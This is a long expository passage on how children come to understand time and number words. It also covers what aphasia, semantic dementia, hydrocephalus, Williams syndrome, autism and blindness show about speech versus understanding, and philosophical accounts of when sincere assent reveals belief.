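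Steele and colleagues tested 304 children aged three to seven, about half English speakers in Austin, Texas, and half German speakers in Vienna. In one task, the child saw a row of seven squares with a sticker for today in the middle and had to add a sticker for tomorrow. A child could get the direction right but not the distance, by placing the sticker two squares to the right, or the distance but not the direction, by placing it one square to the left.

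German has single words for the day before yesterday, *vorgestern*, and the day after tomorrow, *übermorgen*. The German-speaking children were better than the English-speaking children at judging how far away a day was, even for "yesterday" and "tomorrow", which are single words in both languages, but they were no better at telling the past from the future. The researchers suggest that neighbouring words help children to narrow down what each one means. A child who knows that *übermorgen* is two days away has a reason not to use *morgen* ("tomorrow") for that day. This is plausible, but children in Austin and Vienna may differ in other ways. The youngest children also don't fit the pattern, since the English-speaking three-year-olds placed "yesterday" and "tomorrow" better than chance and the German-speaking ones did not.

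In Hindi, *kal* means both "yesterday" and "tomorrow". If children learnt words for yesterday and tomorrow mainly by connecting them with particular events, *kal* should confuse them, because they would hear it used about both past and future parties. Maheshwari and Barner (2025), in *Twice Upon a Time*, tested 112 children aged three to five in and around Delhi who were learning Hindi or English as their first language. Each child played with red toys on one day and yellow toys on the next. The researcher then showed the child a red, a yellow and a blue toy and asked for the one from yesterday or the one for tomorrow. Children learning Hindi did better than children learning English.

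Maheshwari and Barner conclude that children rely heavily on the tense of the verb, much as younger children use sentence structure to interpret "gorping". The Hindi question contained a tense as well as *kal*, and the tense alone narrowed the choice. Only the blue toys could be the ones that the child "will play with". The toys that she "played with" had to be red or yellow, so even a participant who ignored *kal* would be right half the time, compared with a third of the time by guessing. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the children understood the tense than that they understood *kal*. Even with the tense to help them, though, English-speaking four-year-olds who heard "will play with tomorrow" chose the blue toy no more often than chance.

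### Partial understanding or none

Children often learn how number words relate to one another before they learn what each one picks out, and the same is true of time words. A girl may know that "eight" comes after "seven" and that it answers "How many?" without being able to give anyone eight fish. She may know that an hour is longer than a minute but have no idea how long either lasts. In Marconi's terms, her inferential competence is ahead of her referential competence. Colour words fit this pattern less well, because children can pick out a good example of red early on. They take longer to learn the boundary between "red" and "orange", which depends on both words.

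One could argue that a child in this position doesn't understand the words at all. "Four" means exactly four, so a girl who is satisfied with six fish doesn't have a rough version of the meaning, only a sound she makes between "three" and "five". This objection is persuasive for some words. A two-knower can say "nine" in the right place when she counts, but the pointing test gives no reason to think she connects the word with how many things she is looking at.

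It is less persuasive for others. A child who knows part of a word's meaning should be able to do something with it that she couldn't do with a word she had never heard, such as "blicket". A toddler who hears "red" can find the red fish, even if she would also accept an orange one. A four-year-old who knows only that hours are longer than minutes can work out that Captain Blue jumped for longer than Farmer Brown. The toddler responds correctly to a word and the four-year-old draws an inference with one, and both abilities are marks of word understanding. The two-knower can do little more with "nine" than recite it and use it to answer "How many?", which is close to no understanding.

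When a child knows only part of a word's meaning, a listener can also conclude less from her sentences. A four-year-old who says, "We waited an hour," may well mean only that the wait was long, so a shorter wait wouldn't show that she was exaggerating.

### How the tests can mislead

A child may understand a word and still fail a test of it because the task is hard in other ways. In Give-N, she has to remember how many fish to give the bear while she counts them out, so she may understand "four" and lose track of the task. Pointing at a picture is easier. Placing "tomorrow" on a row of squares requires her to treat left and right as past and future, which she may find difficult even if she knows that tomorrow hasn't happened yet.

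Maheshwari and Barner gave the children in Delhi a second task, which tested "yesterday" and "tomorrow" with a story about a character who played with different toys on different days. Hindi learners did worse with the story than with toys they had played with themselves. The researchers also mention a separate US study in which children as young as three succeeded with their own toys but struggled with the story. One difficulty with the story is that its "yesterday" took place a few minutes earlier, on the same day for the child, which might puzzle a child who takes the word literally.

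Differences like these help explain why researchers have concluded that children understand "yesterday" at ages ranging from three to eight. Researchers have also tested different parts of the word's meaning. A child who is asked to find yesterday's toy among three toys has to tell it from today's toy and one she hasn't played with yet, but she doesn't need to know that "yesterday" excludes earlier days.

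Easier tests can instead overestimate what children understand. In their 2021 experiment, Silver and colleagues ended the pointing test if a child got the first three number questions wrong, and they excluded the 13 children who did so from the analysis. A child who is only guessing has a one in eight chance of getting all three wrong. Excluding such children would raise the average score of a group of guessers on the 12 questions from 50% to about 52%. This effect is small, but some of the evidence for partial knowledge consists of scores only a few points above chance.

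Elimination is a bigger problem, because a child can pick the right picture by knowing only what the other one is called. Suppose a boy brings a handful of spoons when his mother asks for four. To check whether he knows the word, she could put four spoons next to two and ask him which is four, but he might get it right just by knowing "two". It would be better to put four next to five and ask several times, swapping the sides.

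## Cases in which speech, experience and understanding come apart

In most children, speech and understanding grow together, so it is hard to tell whether one could exist without the other. A few people have much more of one than of the other. Some children understand a great deal but never learn to speak because they can't control the muscles of the mouth and throat. Some adults still produce well-formed speech after brain damage has destroyed most of their understanding. In a related case, people blind from birth use words such as "look" and "sparkle" without ever having seen anything.

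### Understanding without speech

In 1962, the psychologist Eric Lenneberg described a boy with congenital anarthria, an inability from birth to coordinate the vocal muscles well enough to speak. Stromswold and Lichtenstein (2017), in *The Relationship between Phoneme Production and Perception in Speech-Impaired and Typically-Developing Children*, recount that he had reportedly cried normally as a baby but never babbled. Later he grunted while gesturing and made sounds like yodelling when he played, but nobody could make out a word. His IQ was below average, between 70 and 85. Even so, Lenneberg found that the boy had no difficulty understanding speech, in everyday life or in tests.

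A child who can't speak may seem to understand more than he does, because adults often show what they mean with looks and gestures. A father who says "Get your shoes" often looks at the shoes. Lebrun, in *Clinical Evidence Against the Motor Theory of Speech Perception*, reports that Lenneberg's boy answered grammatically complex questions and obeyed orders from a tape recorder, which gave him no face or gesture to follow.

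Lebrun was arguing against the theory that people recognise speech by working out how they would produce it. He also described a 43-year-old Frenchwoman who could no longer speak and could hardly move, except to bend her forearm. When her doctors read out lists and asked her to bend it at the right answer, she picked out her own name, the year of the liberation of Paris and the answers to simple sums. In the discussion of Lebrun's paper, a participant named Fry objected that patients like her had once spoken, so their brains might still contain the patterns for making speech. The objection doesn't apply to Lenneberg's boy, who had never spoken.

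Other children have also understood speech despite being unable to speak intelligibly. *An Introduction to Psycholinguistics* describes Rie, a Japanese three-year-old who could only whisper two vowel sounds but followed instructions such as "Bring me the little doll from the other room". Stromswold and Lichtenstein tested a boy of three years and five months who had no intelligible words. They laid out 44 pictures whose names were easy to confuse, such as "coat" and "goat", and read out the names in random order. He chose the right picture 42 times. Both mistakes were related to the meaning of the word, as he chose a partly open door for "hall" and an eye with a tear in it for "sore".

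A person can therefore learn to understand a language without speaking it, but being unable to speak may still slow the learning. Redmond and Johnston (2001) describe an earlier study of 48 children with cerebral palsy, half of whom had severely impaired speech or none. The children in that half knew fewer words than the others but did no worse on grammar. Redmond and Johnston asked four children aged 11 to 15, none of whom could say more than a few words, to judge whether sentences were correct. The four noticed errors such as "she are falling" about as well as speaking children did, but had more trouble than them noticing a missing "-ed", possibly because some of the devices such children use to communicate cannot add word endings.

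### Repeating and completing phrases

The American neurologist Norman Geschwind and his colleagues Fred Quadfasel and José Segarra reported a very different patient in 1968. Carbon monoxide poisoning had destroyed much of the outer layer of her brain on both sides, but had spared the classical speech areas and the fibres connecting them. Whitaker, in *Brain Damage and Phonological Organization*, explains that the patient never started a conversation, answered a question or gave any sign of understanding what people told her. Yet she pronounced words clearly, repeated what others said and used stock greetings. She would finish a song or proverb when given the first line. She even learnt songs from the radio that were written after her illness.

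When someone told her, "Ask me no questions," she replied, "I'll tell you no lies." A visitor who heard only this exchange might have thought her witty, but she wouldn't have answered an ordinary question. Her ability to learn new songs is also a caution for parents. A toddler who learns a song in a week has shown a good memory for words and tunes, but may have little idea what the song is about.

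She may have understood some things. She could do some tasks that required her to tell things apart but failed others, and Geschwind (1974) concluded from this that comprehension is not a single ability. He added that some patients who can't follow questions, or commands to move one arm or leg, still respond very well to "sit down" or "stand up". A doctor who tried only those two commands would overestimate what such a patient understands.

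Later papers describe similar patients. *Language as a Threat* describes Mrs A, a retired mathematics professor who understood almost nothing she heard after a stroke. She repeated what other people said, often used ready-made expressions, and sang familiar songs very well, both words and melody. In *Prominent Echolalia From Isolation of the Speech Area*, a man who rarely said anything of his own could repeat whole sentences fluently, and he began parroting his examiner at unpredictable moments. Spared speech areas may not explain every case, however. *Preserved repetition in thalamic afasia* mentions patients who had the same symptoms although their speech areas were damaged.

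All these patients spoke well only when someone else had supplied the words or they had learnt them by heart. Mrs A's doctors classified her speech as non-fluent because she said so little spontaneously. These patients are good evidence that clear pronunciation, repetition and recitation can survive without much understanding, but they could not have kept up a conversation.

### Fluent aphasia and semantic dementia

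Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage. People with its fluent form, Wernicke's aphasia, produce sentences of their own at a normal pace and with normal intonation. But *An Atypical Presentation of Motor Aphasia* reports that they have severe difficulty understanding speech and use irrelevant or non-existent words without realising it. A listener would soon notice that the words didn't fit together. Doctors call this speech fluent because it flows easily, but it is not apt or connected, so it lacks much of what makes a child's talk good evidence of understanding.

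Wernicke's aphasia impairs both comprehension and repetition. In a related condition, transcortical sensory aphasia, patients understand poorly but can still repeat what they hear. *Language and language disorders* notes that they do this without full access to the meaning, so asking a patient to repeat a sentence is a poor test of whether she understood it.

Doctors instead ask simple questions and give simple commands. Oxford University Press' *Spontaneous Speech* recommends also testing grammar, with questions such as "Mike was shot by John. Is John dead?" A patient who knows all the words but assumes that the person named first did the shooting will say yes. Toddlers may rely on the same crude rule in experiments on word order.

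People can lose language without losing the ability to think. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues point out that some people with severe aphasia can still play chess, do arithmetic and reason about causes. A patient who doesn't recognize the word "chess" may still know how to play.

Semantic dementia gradually destroys knowledge of what words mean, and usually of the things themselves, while patients go on speaking easily and grammatically for years. They tend to lose details first, so a patient may call a zebra a horse, and later just an animal. In the late 1970s, Myrna Schwartz, Eleanor Saffran and Oscar Marin studied a woman who now appears to have had semantic dementia. She kept much of her grammar and could read the word "hyena" aloud correctly, but then asked what it was.

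The loss of understanding can be selective. *Quantifier comprehension is linked to linguistic rather than to numerical skills* (Dolscheid and Penke, 2018) mentions patients with semantic dementia who had trouble with words such as "many" and "some" but not with numbers, and others who understood both.

Of all these patients, people in the early stages of semantic dementia would be the hardest to detect in conversation. They can reply on topic, and when they can't find a word, they can say "that thing" or "one of those animals" instead. A test of particular words, such as matching "zebra" to one of several pictures of animals, reveals their impairment. It also takes such a test to find out what a four-year-old means when she talks about hours and minutes.

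### Chatty children with hydrocephalus

In hydrocephalus, fluid builds up inside the brain, often from birth. In 1962, Swedish doctors noticed that some children with the condition loved to chat but often didn't seem to know what they were talking about. They called this the cocktail party syndrome. The psychologist Brian Tew later listed its typical features, including fluent and well-articulated speech, many social phrases, an overfamiliar manner, and a habit of repeating things and making irrelevant remarks. Only a minority of children with hydrocephalus talk like this.

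A girl of six might greet a visitor with "How lovely to see you, I've been rushed off my feet!" Her grammar is fine, and she has chosen a suitable moment. But if the visitor asks what she has been busy with and she starts talking about the curtains, he has learned very little from her greeting. Unlike Geschwind's patient, she can start conversations and produce many sentences of her own, but she has difficulty staying on topic and saying anything definite. Maureen Dennis and colleagues found a similar weakness in the 1990s when they asked children with hydrocephalus to retell stories. The children left out more of the essential content than others their age, and their versions were harder to follow.

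### Williams syndrome and the claim of intact language

Williams syndrome is a genetic condition that usually causes mild to moderate intellectual disability. People with it are often talkative, and in the 1980s and 1990s the psychologist Ursula Bellugi and her colleagues highlighted the contrast between their speech and their other abilities. A teenager who couldn't draw a recognisable elephant might describe one vividly. Some writers concluded that these teenagers had normal language despite a serious general impairment, which would make their fluency a misleading guide to almost everything else about them.

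Later researchers compared people with Williams syndrome more carefully with other children. Dolscheid and Penke tested ten German children and adolescents with the syndrome, whose average age was twelve and a half, and ten typically developing children with the same scores on a non-verbal reasoning test, whose average age was five. Both groups took a language test in which they repeated made-up words and formed plurals. The group with Williams syndrome scored 27.7 out of 33 on average, and the younger group scored 26.9. The language of those with Williams syndrome was therefore roughly at the level expected from their reasoning, and far below normal for their age.

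Dolscheid and Penke also tested comprehension by asking participants to put "all", "none" or "many" of the oranges into a bowl. On a scale from 0 to 3, the participants with Williams syndrome averaged 2.7 and the five-year-olds 2.6. So at least for these words, the participants with Williams syndrome understood what they were saying. But each group had only ten people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between them, and the language test had been designed for three-year-olds.

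*Constraints on language development* describes the view of the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith and her colleagues that a child can get a normal score on a standard test in an unusual way. If so, some abilities that researchers once described as intact only looked intact because the tests were too coarse. People with Williams syndrome do often talk better than they draw, as the early observers said, but their speech is still fairly good evidence of how much language they understand.

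### Echoed speech in autism

Many autistic children repeat what other people have said, a habit that psychologists call echolalia. In 1943, Leo Kanner published the first detailed account of childhood autism, which described eleven children, eight of whom could speak. *Language, writing, and activity disorder in the autistic spectrum* quotes his judgement that, after several years, none of the eight had been able to use language to convey meaning to others.

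Kanner soon found reasons to qualify this. In a 1946 paper, he described a five-year-old, Paul, who would say "Don't throw the dog off the balcony" when there was no dog or balcony in sight. Three years earlier, his mother had used those words to stop him after he kept throwing a toy dog from a hotel balcony. He now said them to himself whenever he felt tempted to throw something. The sentence was an exact copy and sounded like nonsense to strangers, but Paul used it for a purpose, and it described the kind of action he was tempted to take.

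In 1981, Barry Prizant and Judith Duchan examined about a thousand immediate echoes by four autistic children. They considered where each child was looking, what gestures he made and what he did next, as well as the words. They found that the children used echoes for several purposes, such as taking a turn, asking for something or saying yes. If a boy's mother asks, "Do you want a biscuit?" and he repeats the question, reaches for the tin and is content once he has a biscuit, he has probably answered her. Some of the echoes in the study had no apparent purpose, so we can't assume that every echo is a message.

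A useful echo also does not show how much of the sentence the child has understood. The boy may treat "Do you want a biscuit?" as a single long expression for asking for biscuits, and he may not know that "you" refers to the person addressed. His mother could find out more by asking whether he wants an apple, or whether his sister wants a biscuit.

Echoes like this boy's should be interpreted differently from those of Geschwind's patient. *Echolalia from a transdiagnostic perspective* notes that researchers commonly regard echolalia in childhood as part of development, whereas in aphasia it results from brain damage. Bloom and colleagues' recordings showed that children without autism also imitate a good deal at first.

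### From patients to ordinary children

*An Introduction to Psycholinguistics* claims that nobody can produce speech without being able to comprehend it. People with fluent aphasia are a counterexample, but the book's reasons are mainly about learning. A child has to hear words before she knows which sounds to make, and she has to hear them in connection with things and events before she can know what they mean. Adults with aphasia or dementia had understood their language for decades before they fell ill, so they show that speech can outlast understanding. A two-year-old who talked all day without understanding anything would have had to learn to speak without understanding, which is much harder to explain.

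Children with hydrocephalus are more relevant, because they were still learning to talk when the gap between their speech and their understanding appeared. They seem to show that a child can pick up polite or grown-up phrases faster than she learns what they mean. Healthy children do this to a lesser degree when they borrow "actually" or "to be honest" from their parents. A striking adult phrase is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than a plain answer to an unexpected question.

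Rare conditions do little to weaken the inference from fluent speech to understanding in other children. A doctor who learns that a boy has hydrocephalus and often wanders off topic has reason to discount his chatter as evidence of understanding, but no reason to doubt the next child in the waiting room.

### Blind speakers and words for sight

The English philosopher John Locke wrote in 1690 of a blind man who had tried hard to understand colours and announced that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke thought nobody could learn the meaning of a colour word without seeing the colour. If he was right, blind people who talk fluently about seeing use words they don't fully understand.

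In *Language and Experience* (1985), Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman mainly studied a girl called Kelli, who had been blind since soon after birth. By about three, she used "look" and "see" as readily as other children. When the researchers told her to "look up", she kept her head still and raised her hands. Blindfolded sighted children of her age tilted their faces upwards. When the researchers told Kelli to touch an object but not look at it, she only tapped it. When they told her she could now look at it, she explored it thoroughly with her hands.

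So for Kelli's own actions, "look" meant something like exploring by touch. She also knew that other people look differently. When asked to keep her mother from seeing a toy, she hid it, although someone holding a hidden toy can still explore it by touch. She wasn't just repeating the word "look", but she didn't use it in quite the ordinary way either. A visitor who heard her ask to look at a toy would have been right that she understood the word but wrong about what she wanted to do.

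To explain how Kelli could have learnt this, Landau and Gleitman proposed an early version of the idea that children use sentence structure to learn verbs. In "Let's see if there's any juice", for example, "see" comes before a clause about what somebody will find out, which suggests that seeing is a way of getting information. As Gleitman later stressed, structure only narrows down a verb's meaning. But Kelli could also connect "look" with events, because her mother often used the word when something was within reach.

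Later experiments tested much finer distinctions. In *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye* (2019), Marina Bedny, Jorie Koster-Hale and colleagues asked 25 adults blind from birth and 22 sighted adults to judge how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning. For verbs about sight and light, the two groups' judgements were indistinguishable. Blind participants distinguished a long look ("stare") from a brief one ("peek"), and a steady light ("glow") from an unsteady one ("blink").

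Judging which verbs are similar tests inferential competence, though, and a person might do it well by knowing how people use the words together. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny (2019) asked about animals themselves. Participants ordered animals by size and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted people largely agreed about everything except colour.

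The researchers concluded that blind participants had often worked out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. If they had learnt what animals look like mainly by remembering descriptions, such as "elephants are grey", they should have done best on colour, which sighted people found the easiest feature to put into words, but they did not. Someone who knows that an unfamiliar animal is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings, but not that it is pink. Inferring appearance in this way leads to mistakes when an animal is unlike its relatives.

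Locke was therefore wrong if he meant that a blind person can know little about what visual words mean. A blind woman may still not know what it is like to see scarlet, and she can't pick out a scarlet thread by herself. But she can know that scarlet is a kind of red, that it is visible from across a room but not in the dark, and that she can ask a sighted friend which thread is scarlet.

Grounding is a common name for the connection between words and the things they are about, whether through perception, action or a causal history. Blind speakers lack sight but have many other sources of grounding. Kelli could feel the toy that her mother told her to look at, and the adults in the animal experiment had touched dogs and heard birds. Their understanding is good evidence that no single sense is necessary for learning a word like "look", but it doesn't show what a learner with no senses, such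 as a language model trained only on text, could understand.

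## Whether speakers who understand a sentence believe it

A person can understand a sentence and still reject it. Someone who laughs at the idea that the Moon is made of cheese, for example, has understood it. The inference from understanding to belief therefore depends heavily on the speaker having also said the sentence. But young children say many sentences just to play, to sing or to get a sibling into trouble, whether or not they believe them.

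### Kripke's disquotation principle

Kripke (1979), in *A Puzzle About Belief*, set out conditions under which a listener can infer a speaker's belief from the speaker's words. According to his disquotation principle, if a normal speaker of English reflects on "p" and sincerely assents to it, that speaker believes that p, where the same English sentence replaces "p" both times. The name comes from removing the quotation marks, as when a woman assents to "London is pretty" and a listener infers that she believes London is pretty. A similar principle covers people who assert a sentence instead of agreeing to it. Neither principle works for sentences with words such as "I" and "you". If a girl says, "I'm thirsty," her father shouldn't conclude that she believes he is thirsty.

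A normal speaker, in Kripke's sense, uses each word in a standard way and combines the words by the usual grammar, so she means what other speakers would mean. This is the condition that requires understanding. The reflection condition excludes slips from inattention or brief confusion about the words. The sincerity condition excludes lying, acting and irony.

Children often fail at least one of these conditions. A girl who chants, "The cow jumped over the moon," may know all the words, but she hasn't reflected on whether any cow did so. If her father asks, "Did it really?" she may think about it and say no. A boy who holds a banana to his ear and says Grandma is on the phone has chosen suitable words, but he isn't sincere, because he is pretending. A girl who sends her brother to the sofa for the ball she has hidden in the cupboard isn't sincere either. Another child may repeat her mother's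 remark that the wedding is in a fortnight without knowing how long a fortnight is. She may be sincere, but she isn't a normal speaker where "fortnight" is concerned.

Kripke thought the principle looked self-evident, though he feared that some astute reader would find a condition he had missed. The principle is safe because its conditions are strict. A parent can't tell from the words alone whether a child meets those conditions, and has to judge from her tone, the toys in her hands and what she says next.

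According to a stronger version of the principle, a normal speaker who isn't reticent will be disposed to assent to a sentence if and only if she believes it, so her silence is also evidence that she doesn't believe it. This version works poorly for toddlers, who aren't yet normal speakers and may believe many things they can't say.

### Conflicting assent

Kripke used the principle to construct a puzzle. Pierre, who speaks only French, hears about London in France and says, "Londres est jolie" ("London is pretty"). Later he moves to an ugly part of London and learns English by talking to his neighbours, but never realises that he lives in the city he calls "Londres". He now assents to "London is not pretty" and still assents to the French sentence. If we apply the principle in both languages and translate the French, we have to conclude that Pierre believes London is pretty and also believes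 it is not. Yet he has made no mistake in logic and only lacks a piece of information.

Kemmerling (2006) responds by adding the condition that circumstances must be normal in general. Pierre is disposed to assent to one sentence, but also to another that would normally show he lacked the belief the first expresses. Kemmerling calls these counter-dispositions and argues that they cancel each other as evidence. Since we know about both, we can't conclude from the English sentence alone that Pierre believes London isn't pretty, but his neighbours, who have never heard the French sentence, are justified in concluding it. Kemmerling thinks the story leaves open what Pierre believes, although there is some reason to doubt that he holds either belief.

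Pierre's French sentence is thus a defeater only for people who know about it. Children who speak only one language can be in a similar position. A boy might tell his teacher that whales aren't fish, and then tell his grandfather that the whale is the biggest fish in the sea. The teacher has good reason to think he believes what she taught him until she learns what he told his grandfather.

### Believing with a half-understood word

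Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, argued that people can hold beliefs that they express with words they only partly understand. This may seem impossible if a speaker has to use every word in a standard way. His thought experiment has three steps. In the first, a man has many ordinary beliefs about his arthritis, for example that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He also thinks that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this can't be so, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

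Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history, sensations and words, in a community where even doctors use "arthritis" for some ailments outside the joints. He argues that in this community the man would have no beliefs about arthritis, because nobody there uses the word to mean arthritis and the man has no other word for it. So his beliefs depend partly on how the people around him use the word, even if everything inside him is the same.

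If Burge is right, someone can hold a belief while only partly understanding the words that express it. A four-year-old who says "We waited an hour" after ten minutes may believe just what an adult saying it would believe, and be wrong about the wait, as Burge's patient was wrong to think he had arthritis in his thigh. The patient accepted his doctor's correction, which supports Burge's interpretation, because someone with a private meaning for "arthritis" could have replied that he was talking about something else. It is less clear that a young child defers to adults in this way. If her father tells her the wait was only ten minutes, she may insist it was an hour, because to her an hour is just a long time.

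Recanati (2000), in *Deferential Concepts*, considers a more extreme case, in which a woman tells her husband "I have arthritis" because her doctor told her so, but has no idea what arthritis is. The philosopher Keith Donnellan had suggested that she believes only that she has an ailment called "arthritis". Recanati thinks she believes the same thing as her doctor but thinks of the disease differently, as whatever the doctor calls "arthritis". He compares this with the doctor's "you" and the woman's "I", which refer to the same person in different ways. He calls the woman's concept deferential, and says it refers to something only if somebody in the chain of speakers can use the word without relying on others.

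Recanati had earlier compared deferential concepts to words inside mental quotation marks. Andrew Woodfield objected that people learn words gradually, whereas quotation marks are either there or not. Recanati agreed and revised his account so that the borrowed word is a concept from the start, and the learner gradually connects it with other concepts, such as the ability to recognise the thing it names. The new account fits children better, since they seem to learn a word like "hour" a piece at a time.

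A half-understood sentence can be better evidence about the world than about the speaker. If a girl repeats a doctor's statement that her grandmother has arthritis, a visitor has good reason to believe it. He learns much less about what the girl expects, since she may not realise that her grandmother will need help opening jars.

### Believing on a teacher's word

Sperber (1997), in *Intuitive and reflective beliefs*, divides beliefs into two kinds. People use intuitive beliefs automatically in reasoning and planning, without considering how they acquired them. For instance, someone who hears the doorbell believes that somebody is at the door. People hold a reflective belief because another belief supports it, such as the belief that a reliable teacher said it or that somebody has proved it.

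In one of Sperber's examples, a schoolgirl called Lisa hears her science teacher say that there are millions of suns in the universe. Until then, she has taken "Sun" to be the name of a single thing. She now believes intuitively that the teacher said there are millions of "suns", and that there are millions of things like the Sun. But she can't believe intuitively what the teacher meant, because she lacks his concept of a sun. She will still repeat his sentence and draw a few conclusions from it, so people would ordinarily say she believes it. Another pupil, Bob, hears his Sunday school teacher say that the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are one. He knows every word, and he too will repeat the sentence in good faith, but he has only the vaguest idea of what it could mean.

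Sperber thinks some reflective beliefs are only a step on the way to ordinary ones. If a railway employee tells you that the last train leaves at 11:45, you may soon forget who told you and simply believe it. He doesn't think this applies to Lisa, because people can quote words that they can't yet think with. He adds that reasoning freely from half-understood claims would be risky, because people could miss contradictions.

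Philosophers disagree about whether to call Lisa's attitude belief. Moya and Grimaltos (2013), in *Proper Beliefs and Quasi-Beliefs*, argue that a person can consider a claim true without properly believing it. Sperber accepts the word "belief" as long as we recognise that people hold things true in at least two ways. The difference between these ways can shrink with practice. *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing* gives the example of a child who accepts on her teacher's authority that there are negative numbers, although they don't fit what she took numbers to be. When she first says that minus three is a number, we learn mainly that she trusts her teacher. After many exercises, her uncertainty may no longer make any practical difference.

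### Sincere speakers who act otherwise

Some people understand a sentence fully and say it sincerely, but don't always behave as if it were true. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes Juliet, a white professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet she is more surprised when a black student makes an insightful comment than when a white student does. Schwitzgebel, a dispositionalist, thinks it would be misleading to say simply that Juliet believes in equal intelligence or that she doesn't, because she has some of the dispositions that make up the belief and lacks others.

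Other philosophers would say that Juliet has the belief and that her reactions come from something else. Tamar Gendler uses the term "alief" for automatic responses such as the fear of a tourist who steps onto a glass walkway above a canyon, knowing that it will hold. The tourist does step onto the glass, so his trembling gives us little reason to doubt him when he says it is safe. Juliet's surprise is more worrying because it could affect how she marks essays.

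Schwitzgebel applied his account to development in *Gradual Belief Change in Children* (1999). If believing something consists of having many dispositions, a child may acquire them one at a time, and for a while there may be no simple answer to whether she believes it. A boy might sincerely say at breakfast that there are no monsters and still want the wardrobe door shut at night, so his parents would be unwise to rely on his statement to predict how he will behave at bedtime.

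### Children who say that the Earth is round

In *Mental Models of the Earth* (1992), the psychologists Stella Vosniadou and William Brewer interviewed 60 American children in the first, third and fifth grades, aged about six to eleven. Most of the children said that the Earth was round. The researchers also asked them to draw it, to show where people live, and to say where someone would end up after walking in a straight line for many days.

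Only 23 of the children answered consistently as if people lived all over the outside of a sphere. Twelve seemed to picture a hollow ball with people on flat ground inside it. Eight described two Earths, a round one in the sky and a flat one that people live on. Six described a flattened sphere, a disc or a rectangle, and the other eleven gave answers that didn't fit any single shape. Vosniadou and Brewer concluded that children begin with everyday assumptions, such as that the ground is flat and that unsupported things fall, and try to fit what adults tell them into these assumptions.

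If this is right, children can say "The Earth is round" sincerely and mean different things. Children who think there are two Earths don't use "the Earth" in the standard way, to mean only the planet they are standing on. Those who think the Earth is hollow are talking about the right planet but take "round" to be compatible with flat ground. Some children may also hold the sentence as a reflective belief while intuitively taking the ground to be flat. Sperber suggests that adults are also inclined to think of the ground as flat, since most need a moment's thought to see that an aeroplane couldn't cross the Atlantic in a straight line.

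Gavin Nobes, Georgia Panagiotaki, Michael Siegal and other psychologists suspected that the questions had produced many of these strange Earths. A child asked to draw where people live may not know whether to draw the view from space or from her street. Vosniadou and Brewer also showed children a picture of a house on flat ground and asked why the Earth was flat there when they had drawn it round. A child could easily take this as a hint that her drawing was wrong. When the critics let children choose between pictures or models, more gave scientific answers, and few seemed to believe in a consistent alternative, such as a hollow Earth.

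In 2007, Nobes and Panagiotaki reported giving the drawing task to 350 adults. Fewer than half the adults' pictures were scientifically correct, and 15% were the same as those of children who supposedly had a mistaken model of the Earth. Hardly any of these adults can have thought that people live inside the Earth, so the task must sometimes produce such pictures from people who don't believe what they draw. Two years later, Panagiotaki, Nobes and Alison Potton gave 127 six- and seven-year-olds either the original task or a version with clearer wording. The children who got the clearer version showed much more scientific knowledge.

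Vosniadou and her colleagues replied that a child may recognise a correct answer without being able to reason with it. A drawing alone is weak evidence that a child thinks the Earth is hollow, but a girl who picks out the globe may recognise it only from her classroom. To find out what she believes when she says that the Earth is round, her teacher would have to ask several clear questions about what follows from that, such as whether a ship that kept sailing west could come back from the east.

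### Whether a believer needs the concept of belief

All the children in these interviews were old enough to discuss what they thought. One of Davidson's views implies that much younger children have no beliefs. Couto summarises it as the claim that a creature cannot think unless it interprets the speech of another. In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson uses the example of surprise to argue for a connection between belief and language. He imagines believing that there is a coin in his pocket, then emptying the pocket and finding none. He argues that to be surprised, he has to recognise that his belief was false. This requires the concept of belief, the idea that someone can take something to be true when it isn't. Davidson thought that only creatures with language could have this concept.

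In *Davidson on Believers*, Roskies (2015) considers three interpretations of "the concept of belief". The most demanding is the concept that psychologists test with the false-belief task. In a standard version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and someone moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look. Children under four usually choose the box, where the marble is. If belief required success in this task, a three-year-old who fails it could not believe that her ball is under the sofa, even though she says so, crawls there to fetch it and looks surprised when it isn't there.

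The weakest interpretation requires only some idea of an objective reality, and the intermediate one requires an ability to attribute mental states. Roskies argues that evidence from infants and animals refutes Davidson's argument on each interpretation, and that the premises are all true only if the meaning of "concept of belief" changes between them. She also points out that Davidson would attribute beliefs to a silent person, and that people can interpret an animal's behaviour much as they interpret another person's. Sensible behaviour isn't conclusive evidence of belief, but evidence can be useful without being conclusive, and it rarely is conclusive. For example, a rash helps doctors diagnose Lyme disease, although some patients have no rash and many rashes have other causes.

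Infants may even understand something about other people's beliefs. *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task* (Westra, 2016) describes experiments in which infants as young as six months seem to take account of a person's false belief, for example by looking ahead to the place where she will wrongly search. Researchers disagree about how reliable these results are and whether a simpler ability could explain them. The objection to Davidson doesn't depend on these results, because a baby could have beliefs about her bottle without having any about beliefs.

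### "Think" and "know"

Children start talking about beliefs later than they start talking about wishes. In *Children Talk About the Mind* (1995), the psychologists Karen Bartsch and Henry Wellman examined recordings of ten children. Before they were two, the children talked about what people wanted, but they talked about what people thought or knew only from around their third birthday. Bartsch and Wellman paid special attention to contrasts, such as a child saying that she had thought one thing but found another, because a child who says this is unlikely to be just repeating a stock phrase.

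Many earlier uses of these verbs don't seem to be about minds. In 1983, Marilyn Shatz, Wellman and Sharon Silber reported that children first used them mainly to manage conversation, as in "You know what?" Holger Diessel and Michael Tomasello found in 2001 that young children's "I think" often works like "maybe". A boy of two and a half who says "I think it's in the box" may therefore be making a cautious claim about the box rather than describing his own mind. He can believe it's in the box even if he doesn't know what "think" means.

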